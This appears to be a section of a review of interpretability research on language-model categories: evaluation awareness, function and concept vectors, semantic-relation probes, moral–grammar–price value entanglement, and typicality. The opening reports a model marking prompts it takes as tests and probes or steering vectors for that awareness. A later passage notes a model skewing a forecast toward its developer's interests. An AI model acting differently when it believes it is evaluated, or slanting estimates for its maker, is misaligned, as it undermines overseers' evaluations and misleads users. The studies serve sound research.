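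The symbol mostly marks prompts that look like exam questions. It appeared in nearly 100% of answers to MMLU but 5% of answers to HarmBench. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated cut the rate to below 1% on every dataset, so the symbol does not depend on format alone.

Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether several directions could predict the symbol before the model wrote it. They tested within each dataset, so a direction could not succeed just by distinguishing benchmarks from chats. The table gives AUROCs for the 16-pair direction that Heidari and colleagues used and for the best of the other probes. That probe came from points in the original model's reasoning just before that model remarked on being tested.

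| Prompts | 16 matched pairs | Probe from the model's own remarks |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user prompts) | 0.477 | 0.794 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.931 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 |

The 16-pair direction was at or slightly below chance on three of the four datasets. Its high score on BBH means little, because the first word of those prompts, "Answer" or "Make", predicts the symbol almost perfectly. The other probe did well on user prompts but was close to chance on the two datasets designed to study evaluation awareness.

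Yet steering with the 16-pair direction had a strong effect. On user prompts, the model normally wrote the symbol 14.8% of the time. Steering towards evaluation raised this to 37.5%, and steering towards deployment lowered it to 0.9%. The direction may represent being told about an evaluation, since it came from sentences that announce one. Adding it would then work like an announcement in the prompt, which also raised the rate. When the model has to infer from the prompt that it is being tested, it may use other directions. If so, the category behind the 16 pairs is too narrow to count as recognition of being tested in general.

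## Relations between words

"Hot" is the opposite of "cold", as "big" is of "small", and people recognise this relation in an open question, in a multiple-choice question or in French. A language model has a general category for the relation if the same internal activity marks it in all of these cases.

Researchers usually present a relation through a few solved examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", and let the model complete the last pair. No instruction names the relation, so the model has to infer it from the examples, which is called in-context learning.

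### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the components that carry the inferred relation from the examples to the answer. They studied attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head adds its own vector to the activation. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They ran the model on many prompts for one task, such as antonyms, and averaged each head's output at the last token.
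2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the model could no longer infer the relation.
3. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.
4. They repeated this for every head and many tasks, and kept the heads with the largest average effect (10 of the 448 heads in the model GPT-J).

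The function vector for a task t is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task:

v_t = Σ ā_j(t), summed over the chosen heads j

When Todd and colleagues added the antonym vector to the last token's activation, about a third of the way through the layers, the model gave the opposite of a word without seeing any examples. Across six tasks, function vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vectors also worked in ordinary prose. Given the prompt 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J produced the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

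However, the relation a function vector encodes may be coarser than its name suggests. *The imposters among us*, a forum post about Llama 3.2 3B, describes function vectors for moving forward by k months, so that March becomes June when k is 3. Vectors from examples covering all twelve months produced the correct month more often than a month adjacent to the one in the question. Vectors from examples limited to September through December produced an adjacent month 95% of the time for shifts of 2 to 10 months, so they encoded something like "adjacent month".

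These faulty vectors still raised average accuracy from 8% to 26%, because shifts of 0, 1 and 11 months lead to the same month or a neighbour. The error became obvious only when the post excluded cases in which "k months later" and "adjacent month" give the same answer. The model could shift months correctly when given the examples, so the vectors did not capture a distinction that the model could make.

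### Comparing similarities

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, tested whether function vectors change with the format of the question. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and 70B questions about antonyms, categories ("table → furniture") and translations. Each relation was tested with open questions in two languages or language pairs and with multiple-choice questions. The function vectors for open antonym questions in English and French were similar, but the vectors for multiple-choice antonym questions were closer to those for multiple-choice category questions than to those for open antonym questions.

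To find heads that follow the relation itself, the researchers used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares a system's responses to every pair of inputs. The resulting matrix shows which distinctions between inputs are strong in a representation and which are weak (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*).

The matrix below compares the outputs of two imaginary heads on four prompts. In each cell, the first number is head A's cosine similarity and the second is head B's.

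| | Antonym, open | Antonym, multiple choice | Category, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, multiple choice | 0.80 / 0.15 | | |
| Category, open | 0.20 / 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.10 | |
| Category, multiple choice | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.15 / 0.85 | 0.75 / 0.20 |

Head A responds similarly to prompts with the same relation, and head B to prompts with the same format. To score the heads, the researcher makes a second matrix with a 1 for each pair that shares a relation and a 0 for every other pair, then computes the rank correlation between the two matrices. Head A scores 0.83, the highest value possible here because ties in the second matrix keep the correlation below 1. Head B scores 0. If the 1s marked a shared format instead, the two scores would swap.

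### Relations with and without a stable vector

Opiełka and colleagues added up the outputs of the three highest-scoring heads and called the sum a *concept vector*. For prompts with the same relation, concept vectors had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. The researchers had selected the heads for this property, so some of the similarity comes from the selection.

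However, selection could not produce a stable vector for every relation. The best head scored 0.75 on antonym, category and translation, but no head scored above 0.16 on "previous" and "next". The tests of "next" used lists ("Monday → Tuesday") and jumbled rows of letters or words, in which the answer was the item after an asterisk. The 70B model answered 98% of the "previous" and "next" list questions correctly and 62% of the jumbled-row questions, so it could often do the tasks without a shared vector.

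Opiełka and colleagues link the missing vector to poor generalisation. They gave the 70B model puzzles of the form "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?" and the alphabet to use. It solved 35% of them with the normal alphabet, 10% with two letters permuted and none with ten or more permuted.

But the comparison between relations is uneven. A multiple-choice antonym question still tests antonyms, while "next" means different things in "the day after Monday", which depends on a memorised order, and "the word after an asterisk", which depends on position in the prompt.

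There is also evidence of a general "next" operation within memorised lists. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found single attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "January" into "February" and "1" into "2", in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia 1.4B, a linear probe trained to read the last digit of a number also correctly read an item's position in other lists, such as months and letters, in 94 of 102 cases.

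Representational similarity analysis would probably miss such a head because the head's output points to "Tuesday" in one prompt and "February" in another, even though the operation is the same. The low scores for "next" are therefore evidence against a fixed vector for the relation, but not against a general mechanism that computes it.

### Steering with each kind of vector

To compare function vectors with concept vectors, Opiełka and colleagues mixed antonym pairs with English–French translations in one prompt, then tried to steer the model towards antonyms. Function vectors worked better than concept vectors when both came from English antonym questions like those in the prompt, but concept vectors worked better when both came from French ones. Neither had much effect when it came from multiple-choice questions. In prompts with no examples, concept vectors produced the antonym 14% of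 the time in the 8B model and 2% in the 70B model, compared with 50% and 58% for function vectors.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) repeated the comparison with seven relations and four models, this time selecting heads for both kinds of vector from all three formats. For one of the mixed prompts, which ended with "salty", Llama 3.1 70B normally gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

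| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 (starts of French words for "sweet") | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vectors encoded the format of the prompts they came from as well as the relation. The one from multiple-choice questions made the model begin its answer with a bracket, as if choosing option (a) or (b). The concept vectors favoured the English antonym in every case.

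The concept vectors might still have represented "English antonym" rather than "antonym" in general. The researchers tested this with prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish–English translations. Concept vectors from English questions steered the model towards the Spanish antonym, so the prompt determined the language and the vector strengthened only the relation. This is better evidence of generality than the similarity scores, because the researchers had not selected the heads for their effect on Spanish prompts.

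Concept vectors again had little effect in prompts without examples. They seem to strengthen a relation that the prompt already contains, whereas function vectors can introduce one.

### Which heads the model relies on

The two kinds of vector come largely from different heads. In all four models, none of the five heads with the highest similarity scores was among the five with the largest causal effects. Longer lists overlapped more. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top hundred heads of each kind had 28 in common, while two random sets of a hundred from the model's 1,024 heads would share about 10.

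Opiełka and colleagues also checked whether testing within one format had favoured format-specific heads, by inserting head outputs from prompts in one format into shuffled prompts in another. In Llama 3.1 70B, between one and four of the five most effective heads were function-vector heads, and none were concept-vector heads. Inserting outputs into multiple-choice prompts had effects too small (at most 0.02) to be very informative, but outputs taken from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer to open English questions by up to 0.23.

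Function-vector heads can therefore carry a relation from one format to another, even though their vectors for the two formats are almost at right angles. As with the truth probes, low similarity did not rule out transfer. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, reached a similar conclusion using difference-in-means vectors for 12 tasks with eight wordings each. In Llama 3.1 8B, antonym vectors were about 74% accurate both on the wording they came from and on other wordings. Across tasks, the similarity between two vectors explained at most 1.1% of the variation in transfer beyond what the task itself explained. Nadaf tested only open questions, so these results do not cover the change to multiple choice.

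Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations for the separate sets of heads. The concept-vector heads may detect the relation and the function-vector heads then apply it, or the concept-vector heads may form a backup route that the model rarely needs.

A later experiment shows that format-stable heads can matter for behaviour. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models patterns to complete, such as AAABAAA → B, and selected new function-vector and concept-vector heads for this task. They then removed heads in order of their scores by setting their outputs to zero. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads, with the peak at 12.5% of all heads removed. For concept-vector heads, the largest difference was 20.7 points, at 19.5% of all heads removed. The experiment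 does not show whether one set of heads supplies information to the other.

In these models, the most general representation of a relation is not the one that most strongly affects the answer. A researcher who measured similarity in one set of heads and causal effects in another could wrongly attribute both properties to a single "antonym representation". Showing that a model uses a general category requires finding both properties in the same heads or the same direction. The weak steering effect of the general truth direction raised the same problem.

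Choosing heads because their attention pattern fits a task has a similar weakness. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, chose heads this way for sequences of days, months and numbers in three models with about a billion active parameters. In OLMoE, disabling the five chosen heads lowered accuracy by 2 points, while disabling five random heads from the same layers lowered it by an average of 21 points. The effect of disabling random heads varied widely, but the chosen heads were clearly not essential.

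### Probes for semantic relations

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, used probes to study relations between pairs of words. They took synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (more general words, such as "animal" for "dog"), hyponyms (more specific words) and unrelated pairs from WordNet, a dictionary database. They put each pair into neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together", averaged the activations over all tokens and trained a probe to choose among the five labels.

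At the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe recognised 98% of antonyms, 84% of hyponyms, 75% of hypernyms and 74% of synonyms. Antonyms were also the easiest and synonyms the hardest of the four relations in the smaller models, Pythia 70M and GPT-2.

Diera and Scherp place most of the information in the middle layers, because the average layer, weighted by accuracy, was near the middle. But this average would be near the middle even if every layer were equally accurate. For antonyms in Llama, accuracy averaged 91% over all layers, so the information was available in most layers. The location of the best layer was also very uncertain.

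Swapping the two words in a pair tests whether the probe has learned the direction of a relation, because the swap turns a hypernym pair into a hyponym pair and vice versa. In Llama, the probe's accuracy fell from 88% to 81% on pairs that had started as hypernyms, and from 89% to 65% on pairs that had started as hyponyms. The second drop suggests that the probe relied partly on the words themselves or on the fact that they were related. Averaging over tokens may have contributed to the drop by blurring word order, so the result does not show that the model confuses the two directions.

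Diera and Scherp looked for sparse-autoencoder latents that encoded each relation. For Llama, they chose the 256 latents with the largest probe weights for each relation. When they added these latents to the activations for unrelated pairs, the share of pairs that the probe assigned to the target relation rose by 66 to 79 percentage points. When they set the latents to zero, the probe's answer changed from correct to incorrect for 62% of antonyms, 41% of hyponyms, 35% of hypernyms and 24% of synonyms. The effects were much smaller in the other two models.

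Hypernyms were easy to add but fairly hard to remove, which Diera and Scherp interpret as redundant encoding. However, they measured all these effects on the probe's answers, not the model's. Changing the latents that a probe weights most heavily should change the probe's output whether or not the model uses them, so the results show how the probe's evidence is spread over the latents. Removing the antonym latents while Llama completes antonym and synonym pairs would test whether the model relies on those latents and whether their effect is specific to antonyms.

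## Moral, grammatical and economic value

People call a kind deed, a well-formed sentence and an expensive watch "good" without confusing the three kinds of value. A language model trained on their text might have a category for each kind, or one broad category for anything good. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) investigated this with ratings, probes and ablation on the same sentences. The title is their term for the mixing of different kinds of value.

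### Orthogonal sets of sentences

Cho and colleagues used a crossed design, in which the properties are *orthogonal* (neither helps to predict the other). To separate morality from grammar, they described 17 actions (seven good, three neutral and seven bad) and wrote each description in four versions, with no errors, one error, two or three errors, and at least four errors.

One group of 67 people rated the sentences for grammar and another group of 67 rated them for morality, on scales from −10 to +10. The table gives average ratings for four of the 68 sentences.

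| Sentence | Grammar | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life. | 8.88 | 9.05 |
| I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes. | −7.00 | 8.66 |
| I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients. | 8.21 | −8.14 |
| I sells fake cancers medications for desperate patients. | −7.45 | −9.20 |

People's ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of 0.05 over the whole set, so the task does not in itself lead raters to mix the two. The grammar ratings are also a better standard than the error counts, because a few of the "one-error" sentences, such as "I testify against corruption despite threats to my family", contain no error.

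To separate morality from price, the researchers paired the same 17 actions with background objects at four price levels. The kidney donor, for example, notices the nurse's watch, which costs $25, $450, $7,500 or $39,500. Retail prices served as the correct answers and had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's moral ratings of the actions.

However, the object's role in the sentence varies with the morality of the action. The narrator wears or owns the object in three of the seven good actions (shoes, a shirt and a piano) and in none of the bad ones, where it is often on display nearby or belongs to someone else. A model that gave higher ratings to the narrator's own possessions would seem to be influenced by morality.

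### Ratings by model

The researchers asked roughly 30 models to rate the sentences for morality and for either grammar or price. The table shows how strongly the grammar and price ratings of ten models correlated with morality and with the property they were supposed to measure. For price ratings, "morality" means the model's own moral ratings, because nobody had rated those sentences.

| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and actual price (log scale) |
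|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
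| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Morality clearly influenced the grammar ratings of 11 open models: three Qwen2.5 models, two Gemma 2 models, three Gemma 3 models, two versions of Mistral Small and OLMo 3.1 32B. Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to the error-free sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", but 9.29 to an ungrammatical sentence about using "my retirement saving" to fund clean water. Cho and colleagues write that closed models did not show this effect, but their full results include a correlation of 0.56 for the older closed model GPT-3.5.

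The influence on price ratings was more common. It appeared in 10 of those 11 models (all but Gemma 3 27B) and also in four Qwen3 models, two more Mistral models, GLM-4.5 Air, and two small closed models (GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite). Parameter count did not predict either effect.

The two effects can occur separately. In Qwen3 14B, morality strongly influenced price ratings but hardly influenced grammar ratings, and in Gemma 3 27B the reverse was true. A single mechanism that treated all good things alike should have produced both effects in both models.

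Large closed models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed neither effect, but this result covers only direct ratings of short sentences. *Value Leakage* reports that frontier models' estimates can depend on their values, including a preference for morally good outcomes. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would pop when the user was considering investing in Anthropic rather than OpenAI.

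### The asymmetry

Every model rated morality accurately, with a correlation with people's moral ratings of 0.97 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.91 in Gemma 2 9B and about 0.98 in most others. The models' moral ratings had a correlation of about 0.05 with grammar, the same as for people, and close to zero with price. Morality therefore influenced ratings of grammar and price, with no visible influence in the other direction.

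This may partly reflect the choice of sentences. The actions range from donating a kidney to planning a mass attack, and a spelling mistake or a wristwatch is unlikely to matter much by comparison. Pairing serious errors with mild actions, such as taking the last biscuit, would test whether morality still dominates.

The statistical test could also have missed a small effect. Cho and colleagues treated the 68 sentences as independent, so large differences between actions could hide small differences between versions of one action. Comparing the four versions of each action only with one another would be more sensitive.

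Other features of a text do influence moral ratings. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that positive emotions raised seven models' ratings of how acceptable actions were, and negative emotions lowered them. The effect reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgments and was stronger in less capable models. So although grammar and price did not influence the moral ratings in Cho and colleagues' experiment, other features might have.

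### Changing the question

Poor price ratings might also result from the prompt's wording. It presented each whole sentence as an "object", so a model could have rated the economic value of donating a kidney instead of the price of the watch.

Cho and colleagues repeated the ratings with the models that had shown an effect, using three variations of the prompt. They added a definition of the property, added rated examples, or asked the model to reason step by step before answering. The table gives the number of models in which the correlation with morality remained significant.

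| Prompt | Grammar (11 models) | Price (19 models) |
|---|---|---|
| With a definition | 6 | 5 |
| With rated examples | 10 | 16 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0 | 4 |

Defining economic value as the price of the purchasable good in the sentence, whatever its moral or emotional associations, removed the significant correlation in 14 of 19 models. Much of the original effect on price may therefore have come from the vague question. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.01 in OLMo 3.1 32B but rose from 0.89 to 0.95 in Gemma 3 4B, so misunderstanding of the question is a poor explanation for the correlation in Gemma.

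Examples usually strengthened the influence of morality on grammar ratings. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.72. With step-by-step reasoning, the correlation was no longer significant in any of the 11 models, which suggests that they can separate morality from grammar but often don't when they answer immediately. Cho and colleagues report only the correlation with morality under the new prompts, so it is unclear whether the grammar ratings also became more accurate.

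### Rarity, sentiment and brand names

Immoral and ungrammatical sentences may both be rare in ordinary text, and a model might give low ratings to anything unusual. To test this, the researchers measured each sentence's perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity was related to grammar ratings (−0.59) but not significantly to moral ratings (−0.15). The correlation between the two ratings was 0.49 after adjusting for perplexity and 0.40 in a set of sentences with matched perplexity. Rarity is therefore unlikely to explain the correlation in this model, which fits the earlier finding that grammar probes can separate grammaticality from plausibility.

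Sentiment is a more serious alternative, because morally good actions are usually pleasant to read about and bad ones unpleasant. Cho and colleagues wrote new sentences about morally neutral events, some pleasant, such as the first warm day after winter, and some unpleasant, such as a decomposing rat behind a cupboard. They again varied the errors or the background objects.

Pleasantness correlated less than half as strongly with grammar ratings as morality did, and the correlation was significant only in Gemma 3 4B. Cho and colleagues conclude that moral content, not sentiment, drives the effect on grammar. But the correlation with pleasantness was positive in all 11 models, so sentiment probably has a small influence. The comparison also favours morality if a mass attack is a stronger stimulus than a dead rat.

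For price, the correlation with pleasantness was significant in 8 of 19 models. In Qwen2.5 7B it was 0.85, higher than the 0.73 for morality. Pleasant events with no moral content therefore also influence price ratings in that model.

The researchers also wrote sentences in which morality and pleasantness coincided less often. In one, a market trader has a terrible morning but runs after a customer who overpaid. In another, the trader has an excellent morning and keeps the money. The researchers tested only Qwen2.5 7B on these sentences. After they adjusted for pleasantness, as rated by Claude Opus 4.8, morality still correlated at 0.30 with grammar ratings and 0.46 with price ratings. Morality and pleasantness therefore both seem to influence this model's price ratings. The adjustment cannot fully separate the two, because they still correlated at 0.57 in the grammar set and 0.67 in the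 price set.

Brand familiarity might affect the model's internal measure of price, because luxury brands and cheap ones appear in different kinds of text. Cho and colleagues controlled for this when they measured activations.

### Overlapping projections

Morality's influence on the ratings has two possible explanations. The model may have one coarse category, "good", which it uses for all three ratings. Or it may have separate categories, but moral information interferes when it rates grammar or price.

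Activations could help to distinguish these possibilities, but they introduce a third, which is that a vector may have been contaminated by other differences between the examples that define it. Contamination cannot explain the ratings, because the models produced them without the researchers' vectors. But it could create a false impression of overlap inside the model.

For each layer, Cho and colleagues computed three difference-in-means vectors from separate examples:

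- The moral vector came from 48 good and 48 bad actions, such as smuggling water into a war zone and setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami.
- The grammar vector came from everyday sentences with and without errors, such as "She has completed her homework" and "She have completed her homework".
- The price vector came from expensive and cheap objects, such as a superyacht and an inflatable pool float.

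They then checked the vectors on other data. Positions along the moral vector correlated with people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios from earlier studies. The grammar vector distinguished correct from incorrect sentences, and positions along the price vector correlated with the prices of new objects at 0.49 to 0.78. None of the vectors predicted the sizes of animals, the temperatures of US states or the wetness of weather, so they do not respond to just any scale. Beauty, skill or pleasantness would have been a harder test, because these checks don't show whether the vectors separate one kind of value from another.

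When the researchers projected the 68 grammar sentences onto the moral and grammar vectors, the sentences' positions along the two were strongly correlated. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation peaked at 0.75 in layer 21. As in the ratings, positions along the moral vector depended only on morality, while positions along the grammar vector depended on both morality and grammar. Two of the paper's appendices give conflicting results on whether grammatical errors affected positions along the grammar vector in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. One reports a strong effect and the other reports none, though both report an effect of morality.

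The sign is also uncertain. The main text describes the grammar vector as running from incorrect to correct sentences, but the appendix lists the incorrect sentences as the positive set. If the researchers used the appendix's order, the positive correlation would link good actions with bad grammar.

Price had a less consistent relationship with morality. The two sets of positions correlated positively in early layers and negatively in middle layers.

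| Model | Highest positive correlation reported for early layers | Negative correlation in a middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | −0.80 (layer 17) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.25 | −0.47 (layer 23) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.33 | −0.56 (layer 20) |

In the middle layers, good actions therefore fell on the cheap side of the price vector, although the models' ratings placed them on the expensive side. This is hard to reconcile with a single "good" direction that represents both morality and price throughout the network. The reversal could also arise because the price vector partly encodes luxury. The expensive examples are luxuries such as private islands and superyachts, and many of the good actions involve sacrifice, which might put them on the opposite side.

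The method also favors the moral vector. Its examples are first-person descriptions of actions, like the test sentences, whereas the price vector comes from the names of objects. The researchers recorded activations at the last token, which in many of the price sentences comes after the description of the action and well after the object. The activation there may mainly reflect what the narrator did.

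Their control for brand names also suggests that the choice of examples matters. They replaced branded objects with generic ones, such as "Banksy painting" with "famous painting", and recomputed the price vector. The overlap with morality remained, so brand names can't be its only cause. But in Gemma 2 9B, the peak correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.95. If removing brand names can change the result this much, a correlation between projections is a poor measure of how much the model itself mixes morality with price.

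The choice of examples can make the directions for unrelated properties overlap. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) contrasted six unrelated, non-moral properties with the same 40 neutral statements. The six directions had an average cosine of 0.53 because all of them included the difference between marked and neutral text. Cho and colleagues contrasted good with bad instead of good with neutral, which avoids this particular problem.

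They suspect that the overlap starts in pretraining, because people use "good" in so many senses. They found correlated projections in base models as well as instruction-tuned ones, so the overlap does not require instruction tuning, though tuning may still change it. In some layers of Mistral Small 24B, the correlations in the base and instruction-tuned versions differed by 1.07 for grammar and 1.31 for price. A difference greater than 1 means that one correlation was positive and the other negative.

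### Reversing the moral vector

To test whether moral information affects the models' answers, Cho and colleagues changed the activations while Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B rated the sentences. Ordinary ablation did not reliably weaken the moral ratings. They therefore subtracted twice as much:

x′ = x − 2(x·v)v

This *doubled ablation* reverses the activation's position along v instead of setting it to zero. In the earlier example of x = (5, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), it gives (1.4, −4.8) and changes the position from 3 to −3. It makes good actions look bad along this direction, and vice versa. The moral information remains, and a linear probe could still read it perfectly by changing the sign of its weights.

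Reversing the moral vector in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B lowered the correlation between its moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68. If the model had relied only on this direction, the correlation should have become strongly negative. The model must have other information about morality, which may also explain why ordinary ablation had so little effect. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models represent different parts of morality, such as harm, along several distinct directions.

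The same intervention improved price and grammar ratings. In the best layer, the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Intervening in middle layers also moved its grammar ratings closer to people's, although the effect varied by layer. The other two models improved similarly. Ratings of animal size and other unrelated properties did not change consistently, so the intervention did not simply make the models better at rating in general.

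These results are strong evidence against a single category of good. If Qwen2.5 7B used one "good" direction to rate prices, reversing that direction should have made it rate expensive objects as cheap. Instead, its ratings became more accurate, so the model already had information about price that moral information was obscuring. One would expect this if the model had separate categories that interfered with each other.

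However, the improvement could also come from two influences cancelling out, without the intervention removing the moral influence. Suppose a model's price rating is the sum of three equally variable parts: the actual price, morality along v, and morality along other directions. The two moral parts are identical, and price is independent of morality.

| Intervention | What the rating contains | Correlation with price |
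|---|---|---|
| None | price + morality + morality | 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 |
| Ordinary ablation | price + morality | 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 |
| Doubled ablation | price + morality − morality | 1 |

In this example, doubled ablation works best because it introduces an error that happens to cancel another one. If the part along v were larger than the other part, reversing it would make immoral actions raise the price rating. Cho and colleagues report how well the new ratings matched prices but not whether the ratings still correlated with morality, so their results do not show whether the influence of morality was removed or cancelled. They describe the result as a repair, but the same model's moral ratings became less accurate.

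The improvement also doesn't show that the interfering information is specifically moral. The bad actions that define the moral vector include releasing nanobots and hacking missile defences, while the good ones are mostly personal acts of courage. The vector may also include differences in technology, scale or pleasantness. Pleasantness probably contributes in Qwen2.5 7B, because it correlates strongly with price ratings there. Anthropic's emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also vary along a pleasant–unpleasant axis. Reversing a vector for pleasantness would show how much of the improvement depends on morality.

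### A shared route to a verdict

*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) found a good–bad direction from judgments of 175 value statements. Steering a model along it also changed the model's ratings of sentiment. This is evidence that the direction is broad, but it doesn't show that the model lacks finer distinctions. Separate categories could interfere with each other because the model uses some of the same components to produce different judgments. The experiment also covered neither grammar nor price.

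*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found that, in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the same attention heads contributed to and were necessary for both moral judgments and other good-or-bad judgments. The models also contained information specifically about the moral standard. Removing the parts specific to morality lowered the moral verdict by a few per cent in some models and affected other verdicts less or not at all.

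A shared route of this kind could explain most of Cho and colleagues' results. A strong moral signal would affect the model's rating even when the question is about grammar or price, while a weak signal from a grammatical error or a background object would barely affect a moral rating. Step-by-step reasoning could reduce the interference because the model would identify the relevant property before giving its rating.

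Gemma 3 4B is a possible exception. Its price ratings had almost no correlation with actual prices, and they followed morality closely even when the model was given a definition (0.95) or reasoned step by step (0.80). This model may use a coarse sense of "good" when asked about price, although its grammar ratings still correlated with people's (0.80). Disabling the shared heads while models rate grammar and price would test whether morality influences those ratings through these heads.

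## Everyday object categories compared with human ones

People agree that robins and penguins are both birds, but they consider the robin a better example. Psychologists say the robin has higher *typicality*. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch used typicality ratings to develop prototype theory, which holds that people organise a category around its best examples rather than around features that every member shares.

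Human typicality ratings can test the grain of a model's categories without relying on a researcher's own labels. If a model's activations separate birds from furniture, the model matches a human category boundary. If robins also lie closer to "bird" than penguins do, the model matches the finer human grading of typicality within the category.

### Boundaries and typicality

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three classic datasets, two by Rosch and one by McCloskey and Glucksberg. The datasets contain 1,049 items in 34 categories, including doubtful members such as squash as a fruit and a bandaid as clothing. The researchers compared them with more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

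Two kinds of vector represented each item. A *static embedding* is the list of numbers that stands for a word before the first layer, so it is the same in every sentence. A *contextual representation* is the activation at a later layer while the model reads a sentence such as "This is a robin."

They tested boundaries by using k-means to sort the items into as many groups as there were human categories. This algorithm assigns each item to the group with the nearest average, recalculates the averages and repeats. Agreement with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged about 0.45 for static embeddings and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60.

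The static average of 0.45 is doubtful. The paper's appendix lists static scores for each dataset separately, and no model exceeds 0.29 on any of them. Most large models score below 0.1.

Shani and colleagues tested typicality by correlating the cosine similarity between each item and its category with the human ratings. The table gives the rank correlations for Rosch's 1975 dataset, the largest of the three.

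| Model | Static embedding | Layer with the best boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec (2013) | 0.35 | No layers |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| T5 Large | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Most of the correlations are weak, and the older and smaller models show stronger ones than the large models. Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of the structure inside them. They add that the layers with the best boundaries preserve typicality worst. That holds for BERT-large and Llama 3 70B, but on this dataset the correlation rose in 13 models and fell in 15.

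The paper also describes the typicality measure in two ways. In the main text, the measure compares each item with the category's name, but in the table captions it compares each item with the average of a group of items. The two comparisons could give different results, because a word like "bird" appears in different contexts from the names of particular kinds of bird.

### The compression measure

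Shani and colleagues also asked how efficiently a set of categories summarises its items. For n items with vectors e_i, sorted into categories C, their measure is

L = I(X;C) + β · (1/n) Σ ‖e_i − ē_c‖²

where ē_c is the average vector of the item's category. The first term is

I(X;C) = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ n_c log₂ n_c

where n_c is the number of items in category c. It gives the number of bits that an item's category provides about which item it is, so it is a measure of how fine the categories are. The second term, called distortion, measures how far items lie from the average of their category. The weight β sets the balance between the two, and the researchers used β = 1. A lower L counts as more efficient.

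Suppose eight items form two tight groups of four. The distortion values here are invented.

| Categories | Bits | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, with one item each | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Two, with four items each | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| One, with all eight items | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Human categories had a higher L than the k-means groups for every number of groups tested. The researchers interpret this as a difference in strategy, with models compressing aggressively and people keeping "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning.

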